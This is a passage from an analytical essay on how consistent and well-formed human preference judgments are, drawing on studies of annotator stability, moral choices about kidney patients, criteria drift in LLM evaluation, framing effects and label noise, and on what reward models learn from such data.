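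This also matters for the finding that consistent annotators are stricter. Annotators with ratios below the median rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between the ratio and the mean rating was −0.65. The researchers conclude that unstable judgments lean toward permissiveness. But if someone rates every prompt in a theme near 100, her ratings within that theme can't vary much. Dividing by her overall variance corrects for this if she rates all prompts that high, but not if she gives low ratings to harmless prompts on other themes. So part of the correlation may come from the limits of the scale.

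The 18.6% figure seems to add together the results of two comparisons. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators at a time and took the majority verdict, counting a rating above 50 as "harmful". Compared with draws from everyone, the verdict flipped for 17 of the 150 prompts (about 11%) when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 prompts when they drew only from the less consistent half. The two counts add up to 28, which is almost 19% of 150. A developer who dropped the inconsistent annotators would see only the 17 flips.

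Even keeping a random half of the annotators would probably change a few verdicts, because borderline prompts flip easily and PluriHarms includes an unusual number of them by design. The simulation shows that the choice of annotators affects the labels, but not that the new labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering improves a reward model. If the remaining annotators are stricter, the filter has changed the standard of harm as well as the amount of noise.

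### Choosing between kidney patients

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) designed the study in *Moral Change or Noise?* to measure change. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They saw eight facts about each patient, including the number of dependent children, the years of life the patient would gain, and any convictions for violent crime. Each session had 60 pairs and took about 22 minutes, and sessions were about two days apart. The results cover 404 people who completed at least three of the five sessions.

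Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the facts in a new order and the patients sometimes on opposite sides, so that participants wouldn't recognize them. In one pair, patient A is obese, has no children, doesn't drink, and has no convictions. Patient B has a normal weight and three dependent children, but has one drink a day and two convictions for violent crime. They are otherwise the same.

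For each repeated pair, the researchers calculated a participant's response stability:

response stability = times she chose the patient she chose more often / times she saw the pair

Someone who saw a pair ten times and chose A eight times has a stability of 0.8, so she departed from her usual answer 20% of the time. (The paper's wording describes response stability as the share of answers that *deviate* from the usual one. The formula gives the opposite, and it is the formula that fits the stated range of 0.5 to 1.)

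On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time. They did so least on the two pairs where nearly all the facts favored the same patient, and more on the pairs with evenly balanced trade-offs. Someone who answered by tossing a coin ten times would score about 0.62 on average, a 38% rate of departure, because one side usually comes up more often by luck. A 20% rate is therefore about halfway between coin-tossing and perfect consistency.

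Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had already found much the same in a smaller study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They analyzed responses from 19 people in one experiment and 52 in another, over as many as ten sessions in two weeks. In the larger experiment, participants gave their usual answer over 99% of the time on three easy pairs and 86–88% of the time on three controversial ones. Only 5 of the 52 never changed an answer. The paper also cites earlier research by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong on sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether to let one person die to save several, in which 8–20% of participants reversed their verdict when asked again.

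People can disagree with each other even when each of them answers consistently. On one of the controversial pairs in the 2024 study, participants as a group chose patient A 53% of the time, but each participant gave the same answer 86% of the time on average. Most of the split therefore came from people with different and fairly steady views rather than from random picking.

### Carelessness, close calls and indifference

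Boerstler and colleagues found that on one controversial pair, participants took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they didn't, which suggests that rushing didn't cause the changes. Participants also had to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time, so few of the changes were accidental clicks.

The closer the call, the more often people changed their answers. To measure closeness, the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave each fact, then used the weights to score the two patients and compared the scores. Keswani and colleagues found the same pattern in their larger sample, and also found that people who took more of the facts into account changed their answers more often.

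The Bradley-Terry formula predicts the same pattern for someone whose values never change, so the changes are not necessarily signs of thinking. If one patient leads by 2.75 points, she will choose the other 6% of the time because of random error. If the lead is only 1.4 points, she will do so 20% of the time. Indifference could also produce the pattern. As Boerstler and colleagues point out, a person who considers two patients equally deserving can choose one today and the other tomorrow without changing her mind. This is a problem for developers, because close calls reveal the most about how a person makes trade-offs, but her answers to them are the least reliable.

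If people's values drift, their answers should differ more as time passes, which random error around fixed values wouldn't cause. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions for 10,000 random pairs of patients. Agreement between each person's models fell as the time between sessions grew. The trend was weak (a correlation of −0.12) but statistically significant.

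Disagreement between such models is harder to interpret. In the 2024 study, models fitted to two sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of predictions. Boerstler and colleagues then simulated participants who followed fixed rules perfectly. The models fitted to these simulated participants still agreed only 88–89% of the time, because 60 choices aren't enough to recover the rules exactly. So more than half of the disagreement in the study could arise even if people never changed how they decide.

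### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues split their participants at the median twice, once by how stable their answers to the repeated pairs were and once by how well the models from successive sessions agreed with each other.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models across sessions | People | How they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few facts, and relied more and more on the most important one |
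| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Used somewhat more facts at first, then also relied more on the most important one |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many facts throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many facts throughout, but changed how much each one mattered |

A median split puts about half the participants in the unstable group no matter how stable people are overall, so the group sizes don't show how common instability is.

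AI models predicted some groups' choices better than others'. When the researchers trained a small neural network on each person's answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unstable in both ways than for the group that was stable in both. For a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points. These gaps are partly true by definition, since no model can predict both answers when a person answers the same question in two different ways.

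The researchers also trained models on a single session and tested them on later ones. For the group that was unstable in both ways, the models' errors grew significantly with time in three out of four tests. If these people had only been making random errors around fixed values, a model should have predicted their choices as well after a week as after two days. The way they chose seems to have changed, at least for a while.

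Their moral views may have changed, or just their concentration. Members of this group spent less time on each pair than those who also gave unstable answers but whose models stayed the same, so they may have been thinking less. It is equally unclear why some people came to rely on a single fact. They may have been getting tired and looking for a shortcut, or they may have started out trying to consider everything and gradually worked out what mattered most to them. The second explanation would fit Hoeffler and Ariely's finding that people's choices become more consistent with practice.

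### Weak signal, or a view in the making

Ghafouri and colleagues treat inconsistency mainly as a sign of weak data. They would give less weight to annotators who contradict themselves, and they list stability over time as one sign of a genuine preference. Keswani and colleagues ask whether a change was legitimate. They think an AI system should follow a person's new view if she has reconsidered, but ignore the change if she was tired or distracted.

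The first approach seems right for the greeting, since few people would form a new view of "Hi there!" after reflection. It works less well for the kidney patients. Suppose three participants each compare patient A, who has no children, with patient B, a father of three, ten times.

| Ten answers in order | Response stability | What might explain them |
|---|---|---|
| A A A A A A B B B B | 0.6 | She decided that hospitals shouldn't punish people for their crimes, or she got tired and began looking only at the number of children |
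| A B B A B A A B A A | 0.6 | She is indifferent, or she answers according to whichever fact catches her eye |
| A A A A A A A A A A | 1.0 | She has long held a view about this, or formed one in the first session, or always applies the same shortcut |

The first two participants get the same score because the formula ignores the order of the answers. If the first had changed her mind one answer sooner, she would have scored 0.5, which is the lowest possible score and below the average for someone who answers by coin toss. A developer who weighted annotators by response stability would therefore penalize someone for reconsidering at least as much as for answering at random.

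Looking at the order of her answers helps, but it doesn't reveal why she switched. If she had thought again about crime and punishment, a developer should use her last four answers, but if she was tired, the first six are probably better. Her choices are the same in both cases, which Keswani and colleagues regard as a fundamental limit of learning from choices. They call for data on people's reasons.

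Their own data suggest that collecting reasons won't be simple. At the end of the last session, participants rated how much each fact had influenced them. These ratings matched their choices least well among people with stable answers, who tended to name more facts than they seemed to have used. Apparently, people can answer very consistently without knowing accurately which facts influence them. The difference between groups was only just significant, though, and two other ways of asking showed no difference.

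The third participant is an ideal annotator if the goal is to predict her next answer. But she may not have held her view before she was asked, since few people have ever had to decide whether three children outweigh two violent crimes, and even her earliest answer came after somebody posed the question. Repeating the question more times would show how long her view lasts, but it would take a test designed for the purpose to show whether she already held it.

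## Observation: people who work out their criteria while grading

Some researchers have watched people grade outputs and asked them to think aloud, which can show why someone changed her answer. Most of the people they watched were developers or specialists rather than annotators. They were deciding what a good output would be for a particular product, and they could change their minds as they went.

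### Nine developers and 100 tweets

Developers who can't read every output of a language model often write automatic checks, either in code or as instructions to another model. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that helps developers create these checks. It suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and generates several checks for each one. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of outputs good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those grades.

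The researchers watched nine practitioners use EvalGen on a system that extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Six started from the tool's suggestions, one wrote a criterion first, and two graded 5 to 10 outputs before seeing any suggestions.

The graders' criteria kept changing as they graded. Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift and described it as a catch-22, because people need criteria to grade outputs but also need to grade outputs to work out their criteria. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) had already described how a person's idea of a category such as spam can change while they label examples, which makes their labels inconsistent.

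Two of the nine had a rule that the extracted entities should be proper nouns. At first they marked an output bad if even one entity wasn't. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted the rule to require only that *most* entities be proper nouns.

Everyone also had a rule against hashtags in the output. Then one participant noticed that some outputs copied tags such as #justdoit, while others listed "Nike" where the tweet had #Nike. The participant wasn't sure whether a name taken from a hashtag was acceptable if the # was removed, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Of two other participants, one didn't want Nike extracted at all, and the other wanted it without the #. EvalGen gave both the same check, which only looked for the # character, so it matched the second person's grades but not the first's.

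One of the participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule mentioned twice having marked an output bad just to be consistent with earlier grades, without believing it was bad. Shankar and colleagues also saw people go back and change earlier grades. Someone whose standard has shifted can make their grades more consistent in either way, and a developer who screened graders for consistency would approve of both. But matching new grades to old ones preserves a standard the grader may no longer hold, so those grades fail the test of endorsement.

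### Adding a rule and reinterpreting one

Shankar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of drift, and the same five participants showed both. They added criteria when they came across a new type of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had.

A new criterion is often weak evidence of specification. In a later study, a dietitian read a chatbot's weight-loss advice, which recommended paleo diets and carb cycling, and added a rule against both. She had very likely disapproved of such advice for years and hadn't thought to list it. Like any settled view, her rule could pass all four tests of specification.

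Reinterpretation looks more promising, though the proper-noun rule is a poor example. Richardson holds that anything that satisfies a specification must also satisfy the original norm. The two participants changed their rule from "all" to "most", and a list of four proper nouns and one common noun satisfies the new rule but not the old one, so they relaxed the rule instead of specifying it.

These two people may still have been working out what a broader goal requires, such as producing a useful list. That would be true if they relaxed the rule because one stray common noun does no harm to whoever uses the list. But if they relaxed it because too many outputs failed, they only lowered their standard to suit the model. Shankar and colleagues describe participants as reinterpreting criteria to fit the model's behavior, which sounds more like lowering the standard, but they don't report these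 two people's reasons. A researcher could find out by showing the two people outputs from a better model, since they would probably raise their standard again if they had only lowered it to suit the first one.

The hashtag question fits the theory better. A rule against hashtags in the output doesn't settle whether to keep the name once the # is removed. Either answer would make the rule more definite while still excluding the symbol. The participant who raised the question was trying to work out what the rule required in a kind of case they hadn't considered, which is the first test of specification. They also expressed uncertainty before settling on an answer, which gives us rare evidence of a grader's state of mind before a judgment. The choice blindness experiments showed that people can make up reasons when explaining a choice they've already made, but they have less reason to invent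 uncertainty while still deciding.

The study doesn't report the facts we would need to tell whether the answers pass the other tests. A company that tracks mentions of its brand would want "Nike" from #Nike, while a researcher who regards hashtags as decoration might not. To judge whether a participant's answer fitted their other goals, we would need to know what they thought the list was for. We would also need to know whether they applied the same answer to later tweets.

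### Later studies of people forming criteria

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) gave three requests each to five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services. Participants wrote criteria from the request alone, then revised or added to them after reading three chatbot answers.

People in every group kept adding criteria. The dietitians wrote none about visual formatting beforehand and an average of 1.4 afterward. Many new criteria described something in the answers. For example, after one answer began by stating that a product was a poor choice for the user, a dietitian added that answers should say right away whether a product is ideal.

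She may have realized that a shopper needs the verdict first, or she may just have liked what she saw. Szymanski and colleagues wonder the same about their results in general, and how much was genuine drift rather than "overfitting" to the particular outputs. They also put five language models through the same two steps, and the models too wrote criteria around features of the answers. So a new criterion that matches the answers is weak evidence that anyone has thought about what users need. People also had about 15 more minutes to think in the second step. A control group that spent this time without seeing any answers would have shown how much the answers contributed.

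In *MetricMate* (Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), six people, mostly software engineers, reviewed 50 exchanges between patients and a hospital intake chatbot. They too added criteria and redefined old ones. One wanted the chatbot to get to the point without saying it was sorry the patient felt unwell, while two others valued such remarks as empathy. Their disagreement resembles the choice between the two replies to the bereaved user. But participants often brought expectations from their own experience, so these three could have held their views before they started grading.

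Participants could also recognize a bad output even when they couldn't explain what was wrong with it. One objected to a reply that used the phrase "it sucks", paused, and could only say that replies "should not be like that". That counts against relying on the first test alone, because someone can have a standard she can't yet put into words.

A simpler explanation for drift is that people are learning what is in the data. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, watched 12 practitioners refine a language model's scores for things like résumés and patient records. Participants discovered criteria bit by bit, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of taking in the whole range of records. One asked, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" A recruiter who adds a rule about gaps in employment on reaching the fortieth résumé may have learned only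 that some applicants have gaps. She might have told you her view of them that morning. (Three of the EvalGen researchers also worked on this study, so it is not fully independent confirmation.)

Other projects had to decide what a term meant. *PrionNER* (2026), a dataset of labeled medical texts about prion disease, lists rules that changed during annotation. The annotators at first left "died" and "death" unlabeled, but the final guideline counts them as complications. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), no single word limit could define a brief answer, because brevity depended on how much information the question required.

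Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle even with more time, because people adapt them to whatever outputs they see. They compare this to courts, which keep facing new cases. They even say that people can't completely determine their criteria before judging outputs, but a study of nine people in sessions of 45 to 75 minutes can't establish that. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) offers a partial counterexample from a real project. The team clarified wording and adjusted rating scales in response to mismatches found during review, but made no major structural changes after the experts had used the chatbot themselves.

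Some tools deliberately help people settle a vague idea. Google's *Agile Deliberation* (2025) shows content moderators borderline images to help them decide what belongs in a category. In 18 sessions of 90 minutes each, the resulting image classifiers scored over 3% higher on a standard accuracy measure than those produced when people deliberated without the tool. Participants also reported understanding the category more clearly.

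### Measuring drift with an unchanged item

Someone who always grades new outputs may seem to change her standard when only the outputs have changed. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, controlled for this by having people rate the same item twice. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate six AI-generated research ideas and one written by a human. The participants rated the human idea again in a second session, typically about three weeks later. They had not been told that it would reappear.

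The second rating was 0.44 points higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 10, but the difference was not statistically significant. Individual ratings varied much more. The researchers calculated that one person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points before they could be confident that her opinion had changed.

Each researcher also rated every idea on eight criteria, such as originality and clarity. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much each criterion contributed to the overall rating, and they conclude that scientists' leniency changed while their priorities stayed stable. But they estimated these weights for the whole group, so opposite changes in individual researchers' weights would cancel out. Participants also had to use the criteria they were given, which ruled out the first kind of drift in the EvalGen study. They could still reinterpret a criterion,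 and their ratings of the repeated idea were least consistent on clarity. They may have read the word differently the second time, or clarity may just be hard to rate.

Between the sessions, the researchers had tuned an AI system to the first ratings and used it to choose new ideas. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set. Since the unchanged idea had gained even more, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvement disappears after correcting for drift. Their corrected estimate is −0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45. That interval includes a real improvement of 0.29, so the experiment doesn't show that the tuning failed.

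### What thinking aloud can and can't show

A recording of someone thinking aloud can capture a doubt, the example that prompted it and the revised rule, in the right order.

The think-aloud studies had 6 to 12 participants each, and none had a comparison group that thought about their criteria without seeing outputs. The tasks also encouraged people to form criteria. EvalGen has a screen for editing criteria, and people who have to explain their grades to a researcher may develop rules they otherwise wouldn't have formed.

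The participants also had more authority over the task than most annotators. One of the nine EvalGen users decided to analyze the tweets' sentiment instead of extracting names, and an annotator who did that would probably lose the job. A developer can decide how to handle hashtags because the product is hers, but an annotator who decides what "helpful" means is partly choosing the buyer's aims. The annotator may instead guess what the buyer wants, or follow the instructions even when they seem wrong. Drift could be rarer among annotators, or just as common but hidden.

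### What users say matters and what they reward

People who use a chatbot for their own questions don't have to guess anyone else's aims. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested whether such people rewarded the qualities they had called important. It used 29,347 replies rated by 1,396 participants in the PRISM dataset. Before their conversations, participants had said how important it was to them that an AI be factual, helpful, safe, creative and so on.

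Chen and colleagues first measured each quality from the text of the replies. For example, they counted numbers and capitalized words to measure how factual and informative a reply was. On average, people who gave a quality higher priority did not favor replies that scored high on its measure detectably more than people who gave it lower priority.

Participants rewarded features that the survey did not ask about. Among replies to the same message, a reply that was one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale, other things equal. Replies with lists or headings also tended to get higher ratings, and refusals tended to get lower ones.

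The researchers then tried another measure, based on how other participants had rated the model that wrote the reply. Someone who cared a lot about safety, for instance, might favor models that others had found safe. With this measure, stated priorities did predict ratings. The relationship disappeared when the researchers deliberately matched each priority with the wrong quality.

So the apparent gap between what people said and what they rewarded depended partly on the measure. Most of the text measures were poor. The count of numbers and capitalized words was almost unrelated to how factual people thought a reply was. The second measure has problems too. It describes a model's general reputation rather than the particular reply, and models that did well on one quality usually did well on the others.

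The requests people wrote in their own words were more informative about how much they valued length. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. However, the software that looked for these requests missed about four-fifths of them, and participants had a median of only six conversations, too few to estimate reliably how much any one person valued length.

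### Three explanations for a gap

Suppose a user says she cares most about accuracy, then keeps giving higher ratings to longer replies. She may think she is rewarding accuracy when she is actually impressed by length.

Or the researchers may have measured the wrong thing. Longer replies seemed more factual and informative to participants in PRISM, so she may be rewarding what she said she valued, in a form that counting capitalized words doesn't detect.

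Her goal may also have been undecided. She sincerely wants to be well informed, but has never considered whether that means a full account or a quick answer she can act on, and she works this out only when she sees the replies. Her stated priority was true but too vague to determine her ratings.

Chen and colleagues consider the first two explanations, along with statistical effects of averaging and the possibility that preferences depend on context. They don't consider undecided ends separately. Their finding about requests for shorter answers is consistent with an undecided end, since a user could have settled on brevity after getting her first long-winded reply and then stuck to it. But she could equally have preferred short answers before then. The survey had no question about length, so we can't tell which happened.

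They propose an experiment that would vary qualities such as accuracy separately from concrete features such as length. Participants would state both their general priorities and their concrete preferences before rating anything, and each would rate more replies. This should help separate poor measurement from poor self-knowledge. To detect undecided ends, researchers would also have to let people say beforehand that they had no view, and ask them again afterward. The three explanations would then predict different results:

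| Explanation | What she says about length beforehand | How she rates replies | What she says afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor self-knowledge | A definite preference | Against that preference | Much the same as before |
| Poor measurement | A definite preference | In line with it, once the measures are good enough | Much the same as before |
| Undecided end | No view, or none for this kind of question | By a standard that takes shape as she goes | A more definite preference, with a reason |

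A more definite answer afterward would count as evidence only if it also predicted how she rates new replies, including ones where her stated reason favors the shorter reply.

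## What a reward model learns from judgments formed on the spot

If annotators form many of their judgments on the spot, a reward model's scores might reflect either views that people would hold for years or the wording of one set of instructions. Some arithmetic shows why a developer can't determine which from ordinary preference data.

### Four groups of people, one score

Suppose each annotator in a large group compares the two replies to the bereaved user once, and 75% choose reply A, the sympathetic one. The Bradley-Terry formula turns that share into a score gap of ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. At least four kinds of group could have produced that 75% share.

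In a settled group, 75% of people already believe that comfort comes first after a death, and 25% believe that practical help does. Each person reports the view she already has.

In a leaning group, everyone mildly prefers A, but their judgments are noisy, so each person chooses A only 75% of the time. People usually interpret the formula as describing this kind of group.

Followers have no view, so each goes with whichever consideration comes to mind first. The wording of the question makes 75% of them think first of comfort. They form a new judgment the next time someone asks.

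Keepers begin exactly like followers, but their first answer becomes their standard, and they apply it from then on.

The developer might ask everyone again a month later. Settled people and keepers will repeat their answers. A leaner has a 56.25% chance of choosing A both times (0.75 × 0.75) and a 6.25% chance of choosing B both times, so she agrees with herself 62.5% of the time. Followers also agree with themselves 62.5% of the time if what comes to mind the second time doesn't depend on what came to mind the first. If the same wording always reminds the same person of the same thing, followers will repeat their answers too.

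Now suppose the developer adds "clear next steps" to the instructions as an example of helpfulness, and only 40% of undecided people think first of comfort. For followers, the gap becomes ln(0.4/0.6), about −0.41, so B has the higher score.

| Group | Same answer on a repeat | Gap under the old wording | Gap under the new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 100% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Leaning | 62.5% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
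| Followers | 62.5% | 1.10 | −0.41 |
| Keepers | 100% | 1.10 | 1.10 if they have answered before, −0.41 if they are new |

Retesting alone therefore can't separate settled people from keepers. Rewording the question doesn't help if the developer asks the same annotators, because keepers will repeat their earlier answers. The developer would conclude that the preference for A was robust, then hire new annotators and get the opposite result.

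The 35-point shift in this example is invented. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reworded the question in their van game, the largest shift toward the intended rule was about ten points. A shift of that size, from 75% to 65%, would shrink the gap to 0.62 without reversing it.

Small shifts can still grow during training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through similar algebra for annotators under psychological strain. If strain affects 20% of the labels and makes those annotators 15 percentage points likelier to choose a certain kind of reply, the overall share moves by 3 points. Moving from 50% to 53% changes the score gap by about 0.12. Hiring more annotators under the same conditions leaves the 3 points in place. (These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the effect in RLHF.)

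They then trace the gap's effect on reinforcement learning, which penalizes the model for departing too far from its original behavior. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by exp(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If the model was equally likely to write either reply before training, then with λ = 1 it ends up writing A as often as the annotators chose it, 75% of the time under the old wording and 40% under the new. With λ = 0.5, the figures are 90% and 31%. Weakening the penalty further would bring either majority close to unanimity, regardless of what produced it.

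### Randomizing the first framing

A different design can separate all four groups. The researcher writes two versions of the task, one that brings comfort to mind and one that brings up practical tasks, and randomly assigns each annotator to one. Weeks later, everyone judges the same pair again in a neutral version.

The table shows the percentage choosing A in each group. For simplicity, it assumes that the first framing completely determines what undecided people choose, and that 75% of them think first of comfort in the neutral version.

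| Group | First answer: comfort version | First answer: tasks version | Later answer: started with comfort | Later answer: started with tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Leaning | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Followers | 100 | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Keepers | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

If the first answers differ between versions, some people had no firm preference beforehand. If the groups who saw different versions still differ weeks later, when everyone sees the same neutral version, some of those people kept the preference they had formed. Settled people and leaners look the same in this comparison, but each person's repeated answers distinguish them.

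Real annotators will be a mixture. Suppose 85% choose A in the comfort version and 55% in the tasks version. If nobody reacts against a framing, 55% would choose A either way, 15% would choose B either way, and 30% would go along with the framing. If the later figures are 78% and 63%, the difference has fallen from 30 points to 15, so about half of that 30% kept their first answer.

The economists Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show that under plausible assumptions researchers can at least partly identify the preferences of people who choose consistently across framings. In the example, 70 of every hundred people choose consistently, and 55 of those 70, or 79%, prefer A. To extend that figure to everyone, a researcher has to know how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to the framing. If the other 30 were undecided, they had no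 preference to recover.

The test depends on proper randomization. *Does fare communication format matter?* (2026), a randomized experiment on public transport, states that the version a respondent gets must be independent of her background and of anything else about her that the researcher can't observe. A developer who compares labels from before and after a change of instructions violates this condition if the workforce changed too.

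The transport experiment expresses the same fare as CHF 59.20, as "CHF 15.95 more expensive" than the respondent's actual trip, or as "37% more expensive", and anyone who knows what the actual trip cost can convert one into another. Annotation lacks this advantage because an example of helpfulness in the instructions also hints at what the developer wants, so an annotator who picks B after reading "clear next steps" may simply be following instructions. A researcher could avoid this by keeping the instructions the same and varying the item shown just before the comparison, perhaps giving half the annotators a message about loneliness and the other half a message about paperwork.

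The retest shouldn't remind people of their first answer. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 participants from the PRISM dataset after two years and showed them what they had originally written about how AI should behave. 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Many may well have had stable views, but agreeing with an old statement is easier than producing the same one again, and the choice blindness experiments found that people will even defend choices they never made.

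Asking in several ways on the same day doesn't help much either. In the same study, participants' ratings, rankings, bids and other measures agreed on the best of four models about 65% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. The measures would have agreed far less often if participants had no views to report. But participants had just talked to the models, so they could have formed their views during the conversation and then expressed them in every format.

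A difference that lasts for weeks wouldn't prove that anyone had specified an end, since a habit or an arbitrary anchor could also last until the retest. To rule these out, the researcher would have to give annotators new cases, such as the woman whose brother was killed, and tell them about the random assignment to see whether they still stood by their standard.

### What happens when labels are wrong at random

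Nobody seems to have run this test on annotators, so the closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately corrupt the labels. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs after swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a random share of them. One model had 86 million parameters and the other 2 billion, both small by current standards.

Wu measured each model's average margin, which is how much higher it scores the chosen reply than the rejected one, on pairs kept out of training. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the smaller model's margin, and swapping 32.6% halved the larger model's. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen reply gets the higher score, barely changed. The table shows the fall in accuracy alongside what the Bradley-Terry formula implies for the bereavement pair if 75% of annotators choose A before any swapping.

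| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Share for A after swapping | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 75% | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 50% | 0 |

The last two columns explain much of Wu's result. Random swaps shrink the gap by pulling every share toward 50%, but A stays ahead until half the labels are wrong, and accuracy depends only on which reply is ahead. On this pair, halving the gap would take a swap rate of about 23%, which is between Wu's two figures.

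Wu worries that developers who check only accuracy would miss the damage, and a follow-up experiment supports this. For each of 200 prompts, Wu generated 64 replies, picked the best with a corrupted reward model, and scored that pick with the clean one. The improvement over a random pick shrank as corruption increased and vanished at 50%. The corrupted models' own scores for their picks kept rising with the number of replies to choose from. Any scorer would produce this rise, which Wu calls an illusion of optimization, because the highest of 64 scores is never lower than the highest of the first eight.

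Which labels are wrong also matters. Wu separately swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest margins and the 30% with the smallest. The smaller model disagreed with its clean counterpart on 23% of test pairs after the large-margin swaps and on 40% after the small-margin swaps, almost as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random.

This is worrying because people change their answers most often on close pairs, as the kidney studies found. But Wu reversed *every* label in the targeted group. Annotators who couldn't decide would reverse about half of them, which would weaken the signal from close pairs but not reverse it. The targeted swaps resemble the effect of a framing that pushes most close calls the same way, and nobody knows how common that is.

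Random swaps are a poor stand-in for framing in general because they have no direction, while "clear next steps" favors one kind of reply across thousands of pairs. More data helps with random errors but doesn't remove a consistent bias. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), random error changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, yet performance still followed the trend that theory predicts, though a little less closely. The suggested remedy is to collect enough samples for the noise to average out. But if the annotators are followers, collecting more labels under the new instructions will only produce a more precise estimate of −0.41.

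Robustness tests can miss this even when they are presented as covering systematic error. To simulate annotators who consistently misjudge how strong a preference is, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) moves each label one step up or down the scale. Both moves are equally likely, so the errors have no overall direction.

### Context missing from the data

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's answer but isn't an input to the reward model. A framing is one example. Others include who the annotator is, the day of the week, and the instructions she received. In HH-RLHF, for instance, the instructions differed between the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

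They prove that the standard method ranks replies by their Borda count when it is given unlimited comparisons of this kind between randomly chosen pairs. A reply's Borda count is its average probability of beating the others. This ranking can differ from one based on the replies' average value to people.

In the bereavement example, suppose people who think first of comfort give A a value of 6 and B a value of 5, while people who think first of tasks give A 0 and B 10. If 75% of people are in the first group, A's average value is 4.5 and B's is 6.25. But A wins 75% of the comparisons, so the reward model gives A the higher score. The people who chose A preferred it only slightly, but a comparison doesn't record how strong a preference is.

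Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that predict a range of scores for each reply instead of one number. Such a model, trained on the combined HH-RLHF data, detected that information was missing from the data. Penalizing replies whose predicted scores varied widely made the model much less likely to favor replies that complied with requests designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

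A developer can infer from a wide range that annotators' answers depend on something the model has no data on, but not what it is. In all four groups, 75% of the labels for the bereavement pair favor A and 25% favor B, so a model trained only on those labels will learn the same range from each group.

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) try to restore the missing context. They borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgment basic if it is meant to hold in all conceivable circumstances. Most annotation involves non-basic judgments. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor asked it. They suggest this is one reason annotators agree on only about 65% of comparisons.

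Their method first states a context and then predicts which reply is better in it. They show that the error in a predicted gap is at most the sum of two parts: the model's error when given the right context, and the difference between its predictions for the right context and for the one it stated. Suppose the bereaved user wants practical help, and the true gap in that context is −2. The model would predict −1.5 given that context, but it states that the user wants comfort and predicts +1. Its total error is 3, of which 0.5 comes from misjudging the replies and 2.5 from using the wrong context. Asking annotators for more comparisons might then be less useful than asking them what they assumed.

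To test whether models use context, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of more than 20,000 examples in which every preference reverses in another plausible context. Existing models improved when given the context but didn't fully use it. A fairly small model trained on the new data did better than GPT-4 Turbo, one of the strongest models of the time.

This works well for facts about the user, such as whether she is a doctor. It would also let an annotator record a standard she had just worked out, and a reward model could then learn when the standard applies. It works less well if the annotator was influenced by the previous item she judged or the example in her instructions, because neither is part of the user's situation.

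### Learning a feature instead of a reason

The arithmetic so far applies when a developer collects many judgments of the same pair. Most datasets have only one judgment per pair, so a reward model has to use what similar replies have in common to estimate how people would choose. This is harder for open questions. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) asked three people to estimate how ten others would split over each of 150 pairs, then compared these estimates with a reward model's predictions. The correlation was 0.80 for prompts with a single correct answer and 0.57 for prompts with several. The lower correlation doesn't necessarily mean annotators were undecided, since people with settled but different views would also make such prompts hard to predict.

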